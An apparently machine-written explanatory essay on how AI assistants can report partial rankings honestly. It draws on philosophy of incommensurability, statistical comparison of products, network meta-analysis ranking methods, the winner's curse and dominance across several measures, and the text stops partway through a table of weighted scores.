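# How AI assistants should answer "which is best?" when the evidence ranks only some of the options

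## What a partial ranking is, and why evidence often gives no more than that

When someone asks an AI assistant which product, treatment or policy is best, the evidence often supports only a *partial ranking*, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves other pairs unranked. A *full ranking* places every option above, below or level with every other.

A shopper might ask which of four cordless vacuum cleaners is best, or a patient which drug is best for preventing migraine. The word "best" presupposes that one option is at least as good as every other. A full ranking always has such an option, but a partial ranking may not. The evidence may give only a partial ranking because no laboratory ran all four vacuum cleaners through the same test, or because the drug trials compared each drug with a placebo and never with its rivals. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, the philosopher John Broome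 (1997) imagines a government that must either preserve a stretch of rainforest or open it to commercial exploitation. Enormous economic benefits would favour exploitation and minute ones would favour preservation, but Broome suggests there may be a zone in between where neither policy is determinately better.

The notation *a* ≽ *b* means "*a* is at least as good as *b*". In a full ranking, every pair satisfies *a* ≽ *b* or *b* ≽ *a*, and a tied pair satisfies both. A partial ranking also allows pairs that satisfy neither. Usage varies between fields. *Preference rules for label ranking* (Rebelo de Sá, Azevedo and colleagues, 2019), a machine-learning paper, uses "partial ranking" for a ranking with ties and "partial order" for one with missing comparisons. In its election example, a voter who finds two candidates' proposals identical can give them the same rank, whereas a voter who knows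 nothing about the candidates can't say whether they are tied.

### Best and unbeaten

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has long argued that a sound choice does not need a best option. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) calls an option "optimal", or best, if it is at least as good as every other, and "maximal", or unbeaten, if no other is better. A best option is always unbeaten, but options can be unbeaten without any of them being best. If the only options are *x* and *y*, and neither is at least as good as the other, both are unbeaten and neither is best. Adding a third option *z* that is worse than both doesn't change this, although *z* itself can be ruled out.

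A diagram can show how the four vacuum cleaners, A, B, C and D, compare. A and B are side by side at the top, with C and D below them, and a line runs down from one machine to another wherever the evidence shows that the upper one is better. In this example, lines run from A to C, from A to D and from B to C, so the evidence ranks three of the six pairs. It doesn't rank A against B, B against D, or C against D. No line runs down to A or B, so both are unbeaten, but neither ranks as best because the evidence doesn't rank one against the other.

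D can be ruled out because A beats it, even though no evidence ranks D against B. Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection of philosophical papers, has a fruit example with the same structure. A pear is better than an orange, and an apple is unranked against both, so the apple and the pear are reasonable choices but the orange is not. The missing comparison between B and D matters only if A is out of stock, because D is then unbeaten too.

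The drawing also shows that finding the best option doesn't require a full ranking. If a new test put A above B, A would be best, however C and D compare. If the test put B above A, B would be best, because A already beats D and so B would too. An assistant therefore needs only the comparison between A and B to tell the shopper which option is best, and would waste effort looking for all three comparisons missing from the drawing.

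Sen considers it complete reasoning to choose an option that no other option is ranked above. He uses the example of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks. On his reading, one haystack probably was better, but the donkey couldn't work out which, so it starved waiting for a best option when either haystack would have done. His political example is the abolition of slavery. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would probably have disagreed about how large a part markets should play in an ideal society, but they could still agree firmly that ending slavery was an improvement.

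### Why a pair may have no winner

Go back to the missing line between A and B. At least four different situations could lie behind it.

Suppose run time is all that matters, and the *smallest worthwhile difference*, meaning the smallest advantage that would justify preferring one machine to another, is five minutes. Careful tests show that A and B run within two minutes of each other. This is a *tie*. A tie is a finding: it gives the pair a place in the ranking, namely level. It even fills in another gap in the drawing, because if A outlasts D by at least five minutes and B trails A by at most two, B must outlast D too. Nothing needs removing, and further tests would only pick a winner by a margin that no buyer cares about. (Establishing a tie takes a statistical test that rules out a difference large enough to matter; failing to find a difference is weaker evidence.)

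Suppose instead that a reviewer tried one unit of each machine, and the results are compatible with anything from A running twelve minutes longer to B running fifteen minutes longer. The difference may well matter, but nobody knows which machine runs longer. This is an *unresolved pair*, and the remedy is more data. Rebelo de Sá and colleagues liken the situation to comparing two types of apple without having tried either. Sen calls such gaps in a ranking "tentative" when more information or thought could close them, but he warns that some missing information can't be obtained in practice, particularly when a choice depends on future consequences.

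Plentiful data can leave a gap as well. Say the tests are precise, and A runs twenty minutes longer while B weighs a kilogram less. That is a *trade-off pair*: each option is better on some measure, so the order depends on how the measures are weighed. No further test of the machines would help. What would help is knowing the user's priorities, perhaps that the buyer has a bad shoulder, or a large house. The migraine patient is in the same position if one drug prevents more attacks and the other causes fewer side effects. (If one option were at least as good on every measure and better on one, it would win by *dominance*, and nobody would have to weigh anything.)

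The last situation may be impossible to remove. Two options are *incomparable* when neither is better and they are not equally good, even with all the facts and the user's values known. Sen describes a man, Ashraf, who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen holds that Ashraf may reason as far as he can and still be unable to rank one outcome above the other or to call them equally bad. Sen calls this incompleteness "assertive" because it is the conclusion of the reasoning and not a stage on the way. It is also local, since Ashraf can easily say that losing Nineveh would be better than losing the whole of Syria.

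The lack of a common scale for the values is at most part of the explanation for such cases. It makes incomparability possible but doesn't establish it. Sen points out that someone who loves bananas and hates apples chooses the banana without a unit for measuring both.

These causes can also occur together. Two drugs may differ in kind and also have little trial data. A large new trial would then turn the pair from unresolved into a trade-off, and the patient would still have to choose.

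### The small-improvement test

Ties and incomparable pairs look alike from outside, because in both cases a well-informed person declines to put either option first. Philosophers separate them with a test that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz made prominent in 1986 and the philosopher Ruth Chang later named the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells Raz's example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. Now improve the legal career slightly. If the two had been equally good, the improved legal career would have to beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. In general form:

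1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good.

The argument is valid, because anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. Andersson and Herlitz give the example of choosing between a week in Iceland and a week in Seoul, where a nicer meal on the flight to Reykjavik would not decide which trip is better.

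When "tie" means a difference too small to matter in practice, the test needs a large enough improvement. Suppose A and B tie if their run times differ by less than five minutes. A version of A that runs three minutes longer may still tie with B, so a buyer who still has no preference hasn't shown whether A and B were tied. If they were tied, a ten-minute improvement, twice the smallest worthwhile difference, would put A more than five minutes ahead of B. We can conclude that they weren't tied only if the buyer still has no preference after an improvement that large.

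Even then, the result shows only that the two options were not tied. Philosophers disagree about why.

Perhaps one career is better, but people don't know enough to tell which. If so, they aren't justified in asserting the first premise.

Broome argues that the cause is vagueness. An adventurous career can be compared with a series of secure careers whose incomes run from very high to very low. The best-paid secure careers are better than the adventurous one, and the worst-paid are worse. In the middle, on his view, it is neither true nor false that either is better, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. His argument rests on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better. He reasons that the slightest asymmetry should be enough to decide a comparison.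 If so, a zone where it is false that either career is better could not have blurred edges, because in any borderline case one career would be better. He finds sharp edges implausible for words like "better", so he concludes that the whole middle zone is vague.

The philosopher Luke Elson has a counterexample to the principle. He prefers any large country to any country that is not large as a place for a holiday, and has no other preference about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. But France is better only if it is large, which is unclear. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome accepts the counterexample, though he calls it contrived, and defends the vagueness view mainly on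 other grounds. Elson also accepts that view, and argues for it without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, rejects an assumption behind much of this debate, that two comparable things must be better, worse or equally good. She argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par". For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and they work in such different fields that "equally creative" seems wrong too. To argue that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so, working back up the line, Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. Critics have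 asked whether this is a case of the paradox of the heap, in which each step seems acceptable but the steps together lead to an absurd conclusion. I find this the weakest point in the case for parity.

Chang's main objection to the vagueness view, in her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, is that people can settle a vague case just by agreeing on an answer, but can't settle a hard choice that way. If a man is a borderline case of baldness, people can agree to call him bald, and no question remains. But if they declare a career in banking better than one in interior design, the question of which is better remains as open as before. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she also denies that ignorance is what makes such choices hard.

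The dispute matters in practice when choices come in sequence. Suppose someone turns down a banking job for one in design, then later leaves design for an otherwise identical banking job that pays no bonus. Each choice looks permissible, yet the person ends up with a worse job than the one they turned down. Broome replies that however we make "better" precise, at least one of the two choices was wrong. Chang thinks the sequence can be rational, because people are entitled to change direction even if they lose something by it. An assistant that picked freely among unbeaten options in each new conversation could lead a user to make the same two choices.

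An assistant can answer most everyday questions without settling this dispute. On all of these accounts, an assistant that says the lawyer's career is better than the clarinettist's is making a claim it can't support. Also, when two vacuum cleaners or migraine drugs are left unranked, the reason is far more likely to be thin data or unstated priorities than incomparability, and both of those can be remedied.

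### Overclaimed and withheld orders

An assistant can misreport a partial ranking by giving an *overclaimed order*, where it ranks a pair that the evidence does not rank, or a *withheld order*, where it fails to rank a pair that the evidence does rank. With the four vacuum cleaners, "A is the best" is an overclaimed order because no evidence puts A above B. "They all have their strengths, so it depends on you" is a withheld order because the evidence puts A above both C and D, and B above C.

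A single answer can claim both too much and too little. "B is the best, and the other three are much the same" ranks B above A and D without support, and it hides A's advantage over C and D. It also overclaims by treating C and D as equal, because the evidence doesn't show how those two compare.

An assistant that overstates a ranking takes a choice away from the user. If it names only the drug that prevents more migraines, a patient who would accept a few more attacks in return for fewer side effects may never learn that they had that option. When the evidence hasn't shown which of two options is better, calling one the best may lead the user to pay more for an unproven advantage or stop looking for evidence that would settle the question.

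The harm from withholding a ranking that the evidence supports is harder to notice, because a cautious answer seldom looks like a mistake. If trials show that one drug is better on every measure that matters to the patient, and the assistant replies that it depends, the patient may well take the worse drug. Delay can also do harm. When someone has to decide now, Sen calls the advice to go and find more information "an evasion of the question".

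Both errors occur in practice. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models on partly ordered lists. Two tended to commit to an answer when the list implied no order, and the other two often missed an order that the list did imply.

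## Working out which options the evidence separates on one measure

An assistant with test scores or trial results can build a partial ranking on one measure in four steps:

1. Fix the question: which outcome, which options, and what counts as better.
2. Choose a smallest worthwhile difference.
3. Estimate the difference between each pair of options, with an interval showing how uncertain the estimate is.
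4. List the unbeaten options.

The first two steps can decide how firm the answer is. Papakonstantinou, Salanti and colleagues (2022), in *Answering complex hierarchy questions in network meta-analysis*, show this with trials of 18 antidepressants. They simulated 500,000 sets of drug effects from the range that the trials support, and ranked all 18 drugs each time. Only seven rankings came up twice, and none came up more often. Vortioxetine, bupropion and escitalopram filled the top three places in only 19% of the simulations, but all three did at least as well as fluoxetine, an older standard drug, in 92%. The trials therefore support the claim that these three match or beat fluoxetine much more strongly than any claim about which three of the 18 are best.

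The smallest worthwhile difference matters as much. When the researchers required each of the three drugs to beat fluoxetine by an odds ratio of at least 1.25, the 92% fell to 45%. (An odds ratio divides the odds of improving on one drug by the odds on another, so 1 means no difference.)

### Four products and six comparisons

Suppose a laboratory scores four products out of 100. A gets 82, B 80, C 77 and D 70. Each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is roughly how much it would typically vary by chance. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between two scores is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4.2 points. When the gap between two products' scores is larger than this margin, the interval for the difference excludes zero and the test separates them.

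| Pair | Difference | 95% interval | Clearly above 0? | Clearly above 2? | Clearly above 0 after correcting for six comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | −2.2 to 6.2 | no | no | no |
| A–C | 5 | 0.8 to 9.2 | yes | no | no |
| A–D | 12 | 7.8 to 16.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| B–C | 3 | −1.2 to 7.2 | no | no | no |
| B–D | 10 | 5.8 to 14.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| C–D | 7 | 2.8 to 11.2 | yes | yes | yes |

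If any difference above zero counts, A beats C, and A, B and C all beat D. The test doesn't show whether A or B is better, or whether B or C is, so those pairs are unresolved. Only A and B are unbeaten.

The evidence can separate two options even when the intervals around their scores overlap. A's interval runs from 79.1 to 84.9 and C's from 74.1 to 79.9, so they overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference between A and C excludes zero. An assistant that used the common shortcut of checking for overlap would not rank A above C, even though the test supports that order.

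The margin also depends on whether the same panel scored every product. If it did, a generous panel would raise all the scores together, and that shared error would cancel when one score is subtracted from another. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would shrink from 4.2 to 2.9 points, and B's three-point lead over C would just exceed it. Published tables often give only the separate scores and their errors, which isn't enough to calculate the margin when errors are shared.

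No set of tiers fits these results. The test doesn't resolve whether A beats B or whether B beats C, but that doesn't leave A and C unresolved, and the test does show that A beats C. Putting A and B in the top tier and C below implies that B beats C, which the test doesn't show. Putting A alone at the top implies that A beats B, which it doesn't show either. Putting all three in one tier hides A's lead over C.

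Now suppose that a buyer wouldn't care about a difference of less than two points. The test still shows that A is better than C, but not by enough to matter to this buyer, because the interval for their difference starts at 0.8. No option has now been shown to beat A, B or C by two points or more. If A and C cost the same, A is still the better choice of the two, because C is very unlikely to be better at all. The two-point threshold matters more if A costs extra.

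The evidence does not show that A and B are tied, although their scores are only two points apart. To show a tie, the whole interval for the difference would have to lie between −2 and 2. It runs from about −2.2 to 6.2, so A could be six points better. More testing might establish a tie, but only if the scores moved closer together, because an interval centred on a difference of two points always extends past two, however narrow it is.

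Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true difference, so the chance that at least one of six misses is higher. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For six comparisons, it widens the margin from 4.2 to about 5.6 points, and the evidence no longer separates A from C. No correction is needed if the buyer asked only about A and C before seeing any scores. But to answer "which is best?", the assistant looks through every pair for a winner, and the correction makes it less likely to mistake a chance gap for a real difference. With both the correction and the two-point threshold, even C's lead over D is in doubt, while A and B still clearly beat D.

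### Sorting treatments into groups

Medical reviewers face the same problem on a larger scale, because a condition may have dozens of treatments and most trials compare only two or three. They combine the trials in a network meta-analysis, which also makes indirect comparisons. For example, if some trials compare X with placebo and others compare Y with placebo, the analysis can estimate the difference between X and Y.

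The GRADE working group, which develops methods for rating medical evidence, has published guidance on drawing conclusions from such networks. Brignardello-Petersen, Florez and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE approach to drawing conclusions from a network meta-analysis*, give four reasons not to read off the top-ranked treatment:

- It draws attention to one treatment that may not differ importantly from others.
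- Chance may explain the differences in rank.
- Real differences may still be trivial.
- Ranks ignore the certainty of the evidence, so a treatment can come first on the strength of poor trials.

The main example is a review of treatments for acute diarrhoea in children, with 138 studies, 20,256 children and 27 interventions. Only 62 of the 351 possible pairs of interventions had been compared directly. The outcome was how many hours the diarrhoea lasted.

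The method has five steps. Reviewers first choose a decision threshold and a reference treatment, preferably the one with the most links to others. Here the threshold was three hours and the reference was placebo or standard care. Reviewers then compare every treatment with the reference. A treatment moves up to category 1 if its whole 95% interval lies beyond the threshold, and otherwise stays in category 0 with placebo. Yoghurt stayed in category 0 because its interval, 2.1 to 30.5 hours saved, included benefits of less than three hours.

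In the third step, reviewers compare the category 1 treatments with each other, and any that beats another by more than the threshold moves up to category 2. Zinc combined with the probiotic yeast *Saccharomyces boulardii* shortened diarrhoea by 21.6 hours more than zinc alone (interval 9.4 to 33.7), so it moved up. Zinc with micronutrients differed from zinc alone by 0.6 hours, with an interval of about 14 hours either way, so it stayed in category 1.

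Next, reviewers separate treatments whose comparison with the reference rests on high- or moderate-certainty evidence from those with low- or very-low-certainty evidence. The treatment with the biggest estimated effect, 51 hours saved, was a probiotic bacterium combined with smectite, a type of clay. But the evidence for it was of very low certainty, so reviewers using this method say only that it might be among the most effective. They place two treatments among the most effective with more confidence: *S. boulardii* with zinc, which saved an estimated 39 hours, and smectite with zinc, which saved an estimated 36. Finally, reviewers check the groups against the remaining pairwise comparisons and the ranks.

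The threshold also affects the result. Three treatments would have dropped back to category 0 if reviewers had required six hours instead of three. One of those treatments was lactose-free formula, whose interval started at 5.99 hours.

The groups are safer than a list from 1 to 27, but they can still suggest an order that the evidence doesn't support. A treatment needs to beat only one category 1 treatment to reach category 2. Under the same rule, with D as the reference and zero as the threshold, products A, B and C all enter category 1 because they beat D. A also beats C, so it moves to category 2, while B stays in category 1 with C. Anyone who reads the groups as a ranking will conclude that A beats B, although that pair is unresolved.

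The label for the bottom group has a similar problem. The guidance places prebiotics "among the least effective" treatments, with moderate certainty. Yet prebiotics saved an estimated 15 hours, close to the 18 hours for loperamide in the group above, and the interval ran from 12 hours worse than placebo to 43 hours better. That interval is too wide to show whether prebiotics work, so the trials didn't establish that they work poorly. An assistant that uses these groups should check the pairwise estimates before saying that one treatment is better than another.

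The method makes no correction for multiple comparisons. Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that no widely accepted correction exists. A Bonferroni correction for all 351 pairs would roughly double the width of every interval.

### Scores that always produce a winner

Many reviews also give each treatment a ranking score. The simplest score is the probability of being best, which is the share of simulations in which a treatment ranks first. In the product example, A has about an 82% chance of being best and B about 17%.

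Ranking options by their chance of being best can favour those that researchers know little about. Papakonstantinou and colleagues give an example with three treatments whose estimated effects are equal. The treatment with the least precise estimate has a 45% chance of being best, against 30% and 25% for the others. Its range of possible effects is wide, so it often comes first, but it is just as likely to come last.

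The same thing happens with real data. *Agreement between ranking metrics in network meta-analysis* (Chiocchia, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2020) describes a network of nine treatments for high blood pressure, with deaths as the outcome. Only one study linked "conventional therapy" to the rest, and its risk of death could have been anywhere from 0.21 to 3.44 times the risk with placebo. It ranked first on the probability of being best and sixth on SUCRA, a measure described below. When the researchers replaced that study's result with an imaginary, much more precise one, the treatment fell to third on the probability of being best.

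Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health evidence, warns in its handbook against drawing conclusions from only the probability that a treatment is best. In the handbook's example of four treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding, hysterectomy has a 96% chance of leaving the fewest patients dissatisfied. But the 95% interval for its odds ratio for dissatisfaction against Mirena, a hormone-releasing coil, runs from 0.18 to 1.06. That range includes 1, which means no difference, so the evidence doesn't separate the two treatments by the usual standard. Both results can hold because a 95% interval excludes 1 only when the probability that one treatment is better reaches about 97.5%.

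SUCRA, short for "surface under the cumulative ranking curve", uses all the ranks a treatment might have and not only first place. With *n* treatments, it equals

(*n* − average rank) / (*n* − 1)

so a treatment certain to come first scores 1 and one certain to come last scores 0. The P-score gives almost the same numbers without simulation. Rücker and Schwarzer (2015), in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods*, calculate it by taking each rival in turn, working out how certain it is that the treatment is better, and averaging the results. The certainty for one rival is

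Φ(difference / standard error of the difference)

where Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. For product A, the figures are 0.83 against B, 0.99 against C and 1.00 against D, which average 0.94. The other P-scores are 0.70 for B, 0.36 for C and 0.00 for D.

These scores penalise imprecision more than the probability of being best does, but they still put the products in a full order. A reader can't tell from 0.94, 0.70 and 0.36 that A–C is the only pair among the top three that the test separates. Even very small differences produce an order. In Rücker and Schwarzer's diabetes example, metformin has a P-score of 0.782 and pioglitazone 0.775, although the certainty that either drug is better than the other is 0.50. The probability of being best reverses their order, with 23% for pioglitazone and 15% for metformin.

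The scores are also relative, so their average is always 0.5 however much the treatments differ, and they don't reflect the quality of the trials. The probiotic with smectite in the diarrhoea review had a SUCRA of 1.00, the highest possible, although the evidence was of very low certainty. Rücker and Schwarzer conclude that neither SUCRA nor the P-score has a major advantage over looking at the intervals.

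Chiocchia and colleagues reanalysed 232 networks and found that the measures usually gave similar rankings, so a reviewer's choice of measure usually makes little difference. This agreement doesn't show that the rankings are right, because the measures use the same estimates and all of them rank treatments that the data can't separate.

### Building a ranking from worthwhile differences

A newer method starts with a rule for deciding whether each difference is large enough to justify a choice. Evrenoglou, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues (2026) call this rule a treatment-choice criterion in *Producing treatment hierarchies in network meta-analysis using probabilistic models and treatment-choice criteria*. They set a smallest worthwhile difference and use it to define a range of equivalence. If the smallest worthwhile odds ratio is 1.20, the range runs from 0.83 (1/1.20) to 1.20.

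The criterion records a tie when the estimate lies inside the range or when its interval extends past both ends. Otherwise, it records a preference for the treatment with the better estimate.

This use of "tie" covers both true ties and unresolved pairs. An odds ratio of 1.02 counts as a tie whether its interval runs from 0.95 to 1.10 or from 0.5 to 2.1. That may be acceptable as a step in a calculation, but an assistant that used "tie" for the wider interval would be telling a patient that the choice doesn't matter when nobody knows whether it does.

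The criterion can also rank one product above another on weak evidence. With a worthwhile difference of two points, products A and B count as a tie. The estimated difference between B and C is three points, which is outside the range of −2 to 2, and its interval (−1.2 to 7.2) extends past only the upper end of that range. B therefore ranks above C, even though the interval includes zero.

The next step turns the preferences into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use for sports tournaments. Each treatment has an "ability", a positive number that measures its tendency to win comparisons. If X has ability *x* and Y has ability *y*, then

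Pr(X beats Y) = *x* / (*x* + *y*)

Only the ratio of the abilities matters. If X has four times the ability of Y, it wins 80% of the time. This formula leaves no room for ties, so Evrenoglou and colleagues use an extension that Roger Davidson published in 1970:

Pr(X beats Y) = *x* / (*x* + *y* + ν√(*xy*))

Pr(tie) = ν√(*xy*) / (*x* + *y* + ν√(*xy*))

The number ν (nu) reflects how common ties are in the network. With ν = 1 and abilities of 4 and 1, X wins 57% of the time, Y wins 14%, and they tie 29% of the time. Ties are most likely when the abilities are equal. The method finds the abilities and the value of ν that best fit the recorded preferences and ties.

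The researchers applied this criterion to 179 trials of 18 antidepressants, using a smallest worthwhile odds ratio of 1.20. Only 32% of the 153 pairs gave a preference. Escitalopram ranked first, and vortioxetine and bupropion tied for second. Vortioxetine had the largest estimated effect and ranked first on both the P-score and the probability of being best, but its estimates were the least precise, so it received fewer preferences under the new criterion. When the researchers raised the smallest worthwhile odds ratio above 1.20, vortioxetine ranked first. Which antidepressant ranked best therefore depended on both the method and the size of benefit considered worthwhile.

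The method has the advantage of sometimes giving no ranking. In 21 of 174 published networks, the criterion found only ties, so the model could not estimate any abilities. Evrenoglou and colleagues regard this as a safeguard. But a few preferences can be enough for the model to score every treatment, including those in pairs that the criterion left undecided. The model also treats the pairs as separate contests, although they share trials, so it may make the abilities look more certain than they are. The table of pairwise results is therefore more useful to an assistant than the final ranking.

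### Reporting only the orders that the data support

Another approach is to search for partial rankings directly. *Uncovering All Highly Credible Binary Treatment Hierarchy Questions in Network Meta-Analysis* (Daly, Tan and Béliveau, 2025) presents software that searches for every statement about the order of the treatments that has at least a 95% probability of being true. It starts with pairs and extends them into longer chains, dropping any chain that falls below 95%. It then removes statements that others already imply.

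One analysis used trials that recorded how many people developed diabetes while taking one of five types of blood-pressure drug or a placebo. No full order of the six options reached 95% probability, but many partial orders did. For example, there was a 99% probability that angiotensin receptor blockers (ARBs) were better than calcium channel blockers, which were better than diuretics. There was a 98% probability that beta-blockers and diuretics ranked in the last two places. The data did not clearly separate ARBs from ACE inhibitors at the top.

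Evrenoglou and colleagues analysed the same network with five ranking methods, and all five put ARBs first. The partial orders show that ACE inhibitors could still be best, so the agreement among the rankings does not prove that ARBs are the best option.

For the 18 antidepressants, Daly and colleagues found that only 35 of the 153 pairs reached 95%, and no chain of three or more drugs did. The treatment-choice criterion gave more preferences, about 49, even though it was meant to count only worthwhile differences. Any pair whose 95% interval excludes the value for no difference should pass Daly's test, so a dozen or more of those 49 preferences probably rest on intervals that include that value.

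A user may instead ask where one option stands, for example whether a school is in the top ten. A confidence set for the option's rank answers that question. *Inference for ranks with applications to mobility across neighbourhoods and academic achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues) develops the method, and *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software for it. The set is simple to calculate from the pairwise comparisons. Among *p* options, an option's best possible rank is one plus the number of options that clearly beat it, and its worst is *p* minus the number it clearly beats.

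The margin depends on whether the user asks about one option or all of them. For a question about A alone, the method covers only A's three comparisons, and the margin is just under five points. A's five-point lead over C narrowly exceeds it, so A ranks first or second. Ranking all four products at once requires covering all six comparisons, which raises the margin to about 5.4 points. This is a little narrower than the Bonferroni margin because it accounts for the overlap between comparisons that share a product. At 5.4 points, A, B and C could each rank anywhere from first to third, and D is fourth. A's lead over C is therefore borderline, and an assistant shouldn't rely on it much.

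These sets also give the list of unbeaten options, which here is A, B and C.

How informative the sets are depends on how many options there are and how precisely they have been measured. Mogstad and colleagues found that conclusions about which countries do best and worst in school tests were fairly robust. Rankings of the 50 most populous US commuting zones by social mobility were also informative, but rankings of all commuting zones, or of smaller areas such as counties, were much less so.

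### Why the top score is usually too high

An assistant can identify the unbeaten options correctly and still mislead by quoting the winner's score, because an option is more likely to come top when chance has pushed its score up. Economists call this problem the winner's curse, and *Inference on Winners* is the main study of it.

The product test shows how large the winner's curse can be. If all four products had a true score of 80 and the standard error was 1.5, the top score would still average about 81.5, and the winner would lead the runner-up by about 1.1 points on average. If the true scores were 82, 80, 77 and 70, the bias would fall to about half a point, because the best product, A, would usually score highest. The bias is largest when the leading options are close, which is also when users most need help choosing.

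In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) study JOBSTART, a job training trial for high school dropouts. Of its 13 sites, only San Jose had a large and statistically significant effect, raising two-year earnings by more than $6,500. The US Department of Labor then tried to copy the programme at 12 other sites, where the estimated effect was a $1,135 fall in earnings. In simulations based on the original trial, the usual estimate for the winning site was too high about 85% of the time, and the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time.

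The winner's curse often inflates the top option's score, but that option can still be better than the rest. When Andrews and colleagues corrected the San Jose estimate for the curse, it changed little, and they conclude that the curse alone can't explain the failed replication. San Jose's lead was large compared with its margin of error, and the programme had also done well in a separate trial.

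The correction mattered more in another of their examples. Across 50 US areas, they selected the neighbourhoods where children from poorer families seemed to have the best prospects. By the usual estimates, children who grew up in these neighbourhoods had adult incomes 12.25 percentile points higher than those who grew up in the typical neighbourhood of families with housing vouchers. Their recommended "hybrid" correction reduced this to 10.27 points, and a stricter "conditional" one to 8.19. The advantage remained, but the average width of the intervals grew from 1.13 points to 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional one.

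The conditional method is so imprecise because it has to account for this particular option having won. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), its intervals can become infinitely wide when the top options perform about equally well. The hybrid method prevents this by combining the conditional interval with a wide interval that holds for every option at once. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gets shorter intervals than existing methods by adding a little randomness to the selection, and lists AI model leaderboards as a possible use.

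Most assistants will have only a published table of scores, so they can't make these corrections confidently. They can still avoid presenting the winner's score, or its lead, as a prediction of what the user will get. Comparisons adjusted for testing every pair at once remain valid after someone picks the winner, so the list of unbeaten options doesn't need further correction.

The simplest way to avoid the winner's curse is to estimate how good the winner is from data that weren't used to choose it. One way to get such data is to choose with half the existing data and keep the other half for the estimate. But this leads to worse choices. In the JOBSTART simulations, it cut the average benefit of the selected site by more than 25%. If someone can run another test, it is better to choose with all the existing data and then retest the leaders. For the four products, that means testing new units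 of A, B and C. The new scores would be free of the winner's curse and would help show which of the three is best.

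## Ranking on several measures when users weigh them differently

Most choices involve more than one measure, and each measure gives its own ranking. The safest way to combine the rankings is to look for dominance, where one option is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one. The dominant option is the better of the two for every user who cares about all of those measures and no others, however they weigh them.

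Suppose five drugs have these scores out of 10, where higher is better. For now, treat the scores as exact.

| Drug | Benefit | Tolerability |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3 |
| Q | 7 | 7 |
| R | 3 | 9 |
| S | 6 | 5 |
| T | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Q and T each dominate S because they score higher on both measures. The other eight pairs are trade-off pairs, so P, Q, R and T are all unbeaten and only S can be ruled out.

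### Drawing which options dominate which

The earlier drawing of four vacuum cleaners was a *Hasse diagram*, which leaves out any line that the others imply. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, the diagram has lines from X to Y and from Y to Z, but not from X to Z. For the five drugs, it has lines from Q to S and from T to S, and none to or from P or R.

Rücker and Schwarzer, who devised the P-score, brought these diagrams to network meta-analysis in 2017. Their method gives every treatment a P-score on each outcome, and ranks one treatment above another only if the first does at least as well on every outcome. One example in R Documentation's *Partial order of treatments in network meta-analysis*, the manual page for their software, compares nine depression treatments on early response and remission, then adds dropouts and side effects. A second example, on seven treatments for advanced cancer of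 the upper throat, lists the P-scores (given here as percentages), so readers can see how adding outcomes affects the ranking. "Chemoradiotherapy" means giving chemotherapy and radiotherapy together.

| Treatment | Overall survival | Survival without progression | Local control | Distant control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemoradiotherapy, then chemotherapy | 96 | 94 | 82 | 72 |
| Chemoradiotherapy | 70 | 52 | 37 | 48 |
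| Chemotherapy, then chemoradiotherapy | 63 | 79 | 47 | 95 |
| Chemotherapy, radiotherapy, chemotherapy | 45 | 39 | 90 | 10 |
| Chemotherapy, then radiotherapy | 33 | 46 | 27 | 76 |
| Radiotherapy, then chemotherapy | 28 | 36 | 58 | 32 |
| Radiotherapy alone | 15 | 4 | 9 | 16 |

On the two survival outcomes, chemoradiotherapy followed by chemotherapy ranks above every other treatment, and only two of the 21 pairs of treatments are trade-offs, in which each treatment does better on at least one outcome. Adding local and distant control raises the number of trade-offs to 13 and leaves three treatments that no other treatment ranks above. Chemotherapy before and after radiotherapy is far ahead of radiotherapy alone on three outcomes, but it no longer ranks above it because it scores 10 against 16 on the fourth.

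Adding a measure can end one option's dominance over another, but it can create dominance only if the two were tied on every other measure. If an assistant leaves out a measure that matters to the user, it may claim a ranking that the evidence doesn't support. If it adds measures that hardly matter, or counts tiny differences on them, almost every pair of options involves a trade-off, and the assistant withholds rankings that the evidence supports.

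### How the best option changes with the weights

To go beyond dominance, someone has to decide how much each measure counts. The usual way is a weighted sum. If *w* is the weight on benefit, between 0 and 1, each drug's total is

*w* × benefit + (1 − *w*) × tolerability

This gives 3 + 6*w* for P, 7 for Q, 9 − 6*w* for R, 5 + *w* for S and 5.5 + 2*w* for T.

| Weight on benefit | P | Q | R | S | T | Best |
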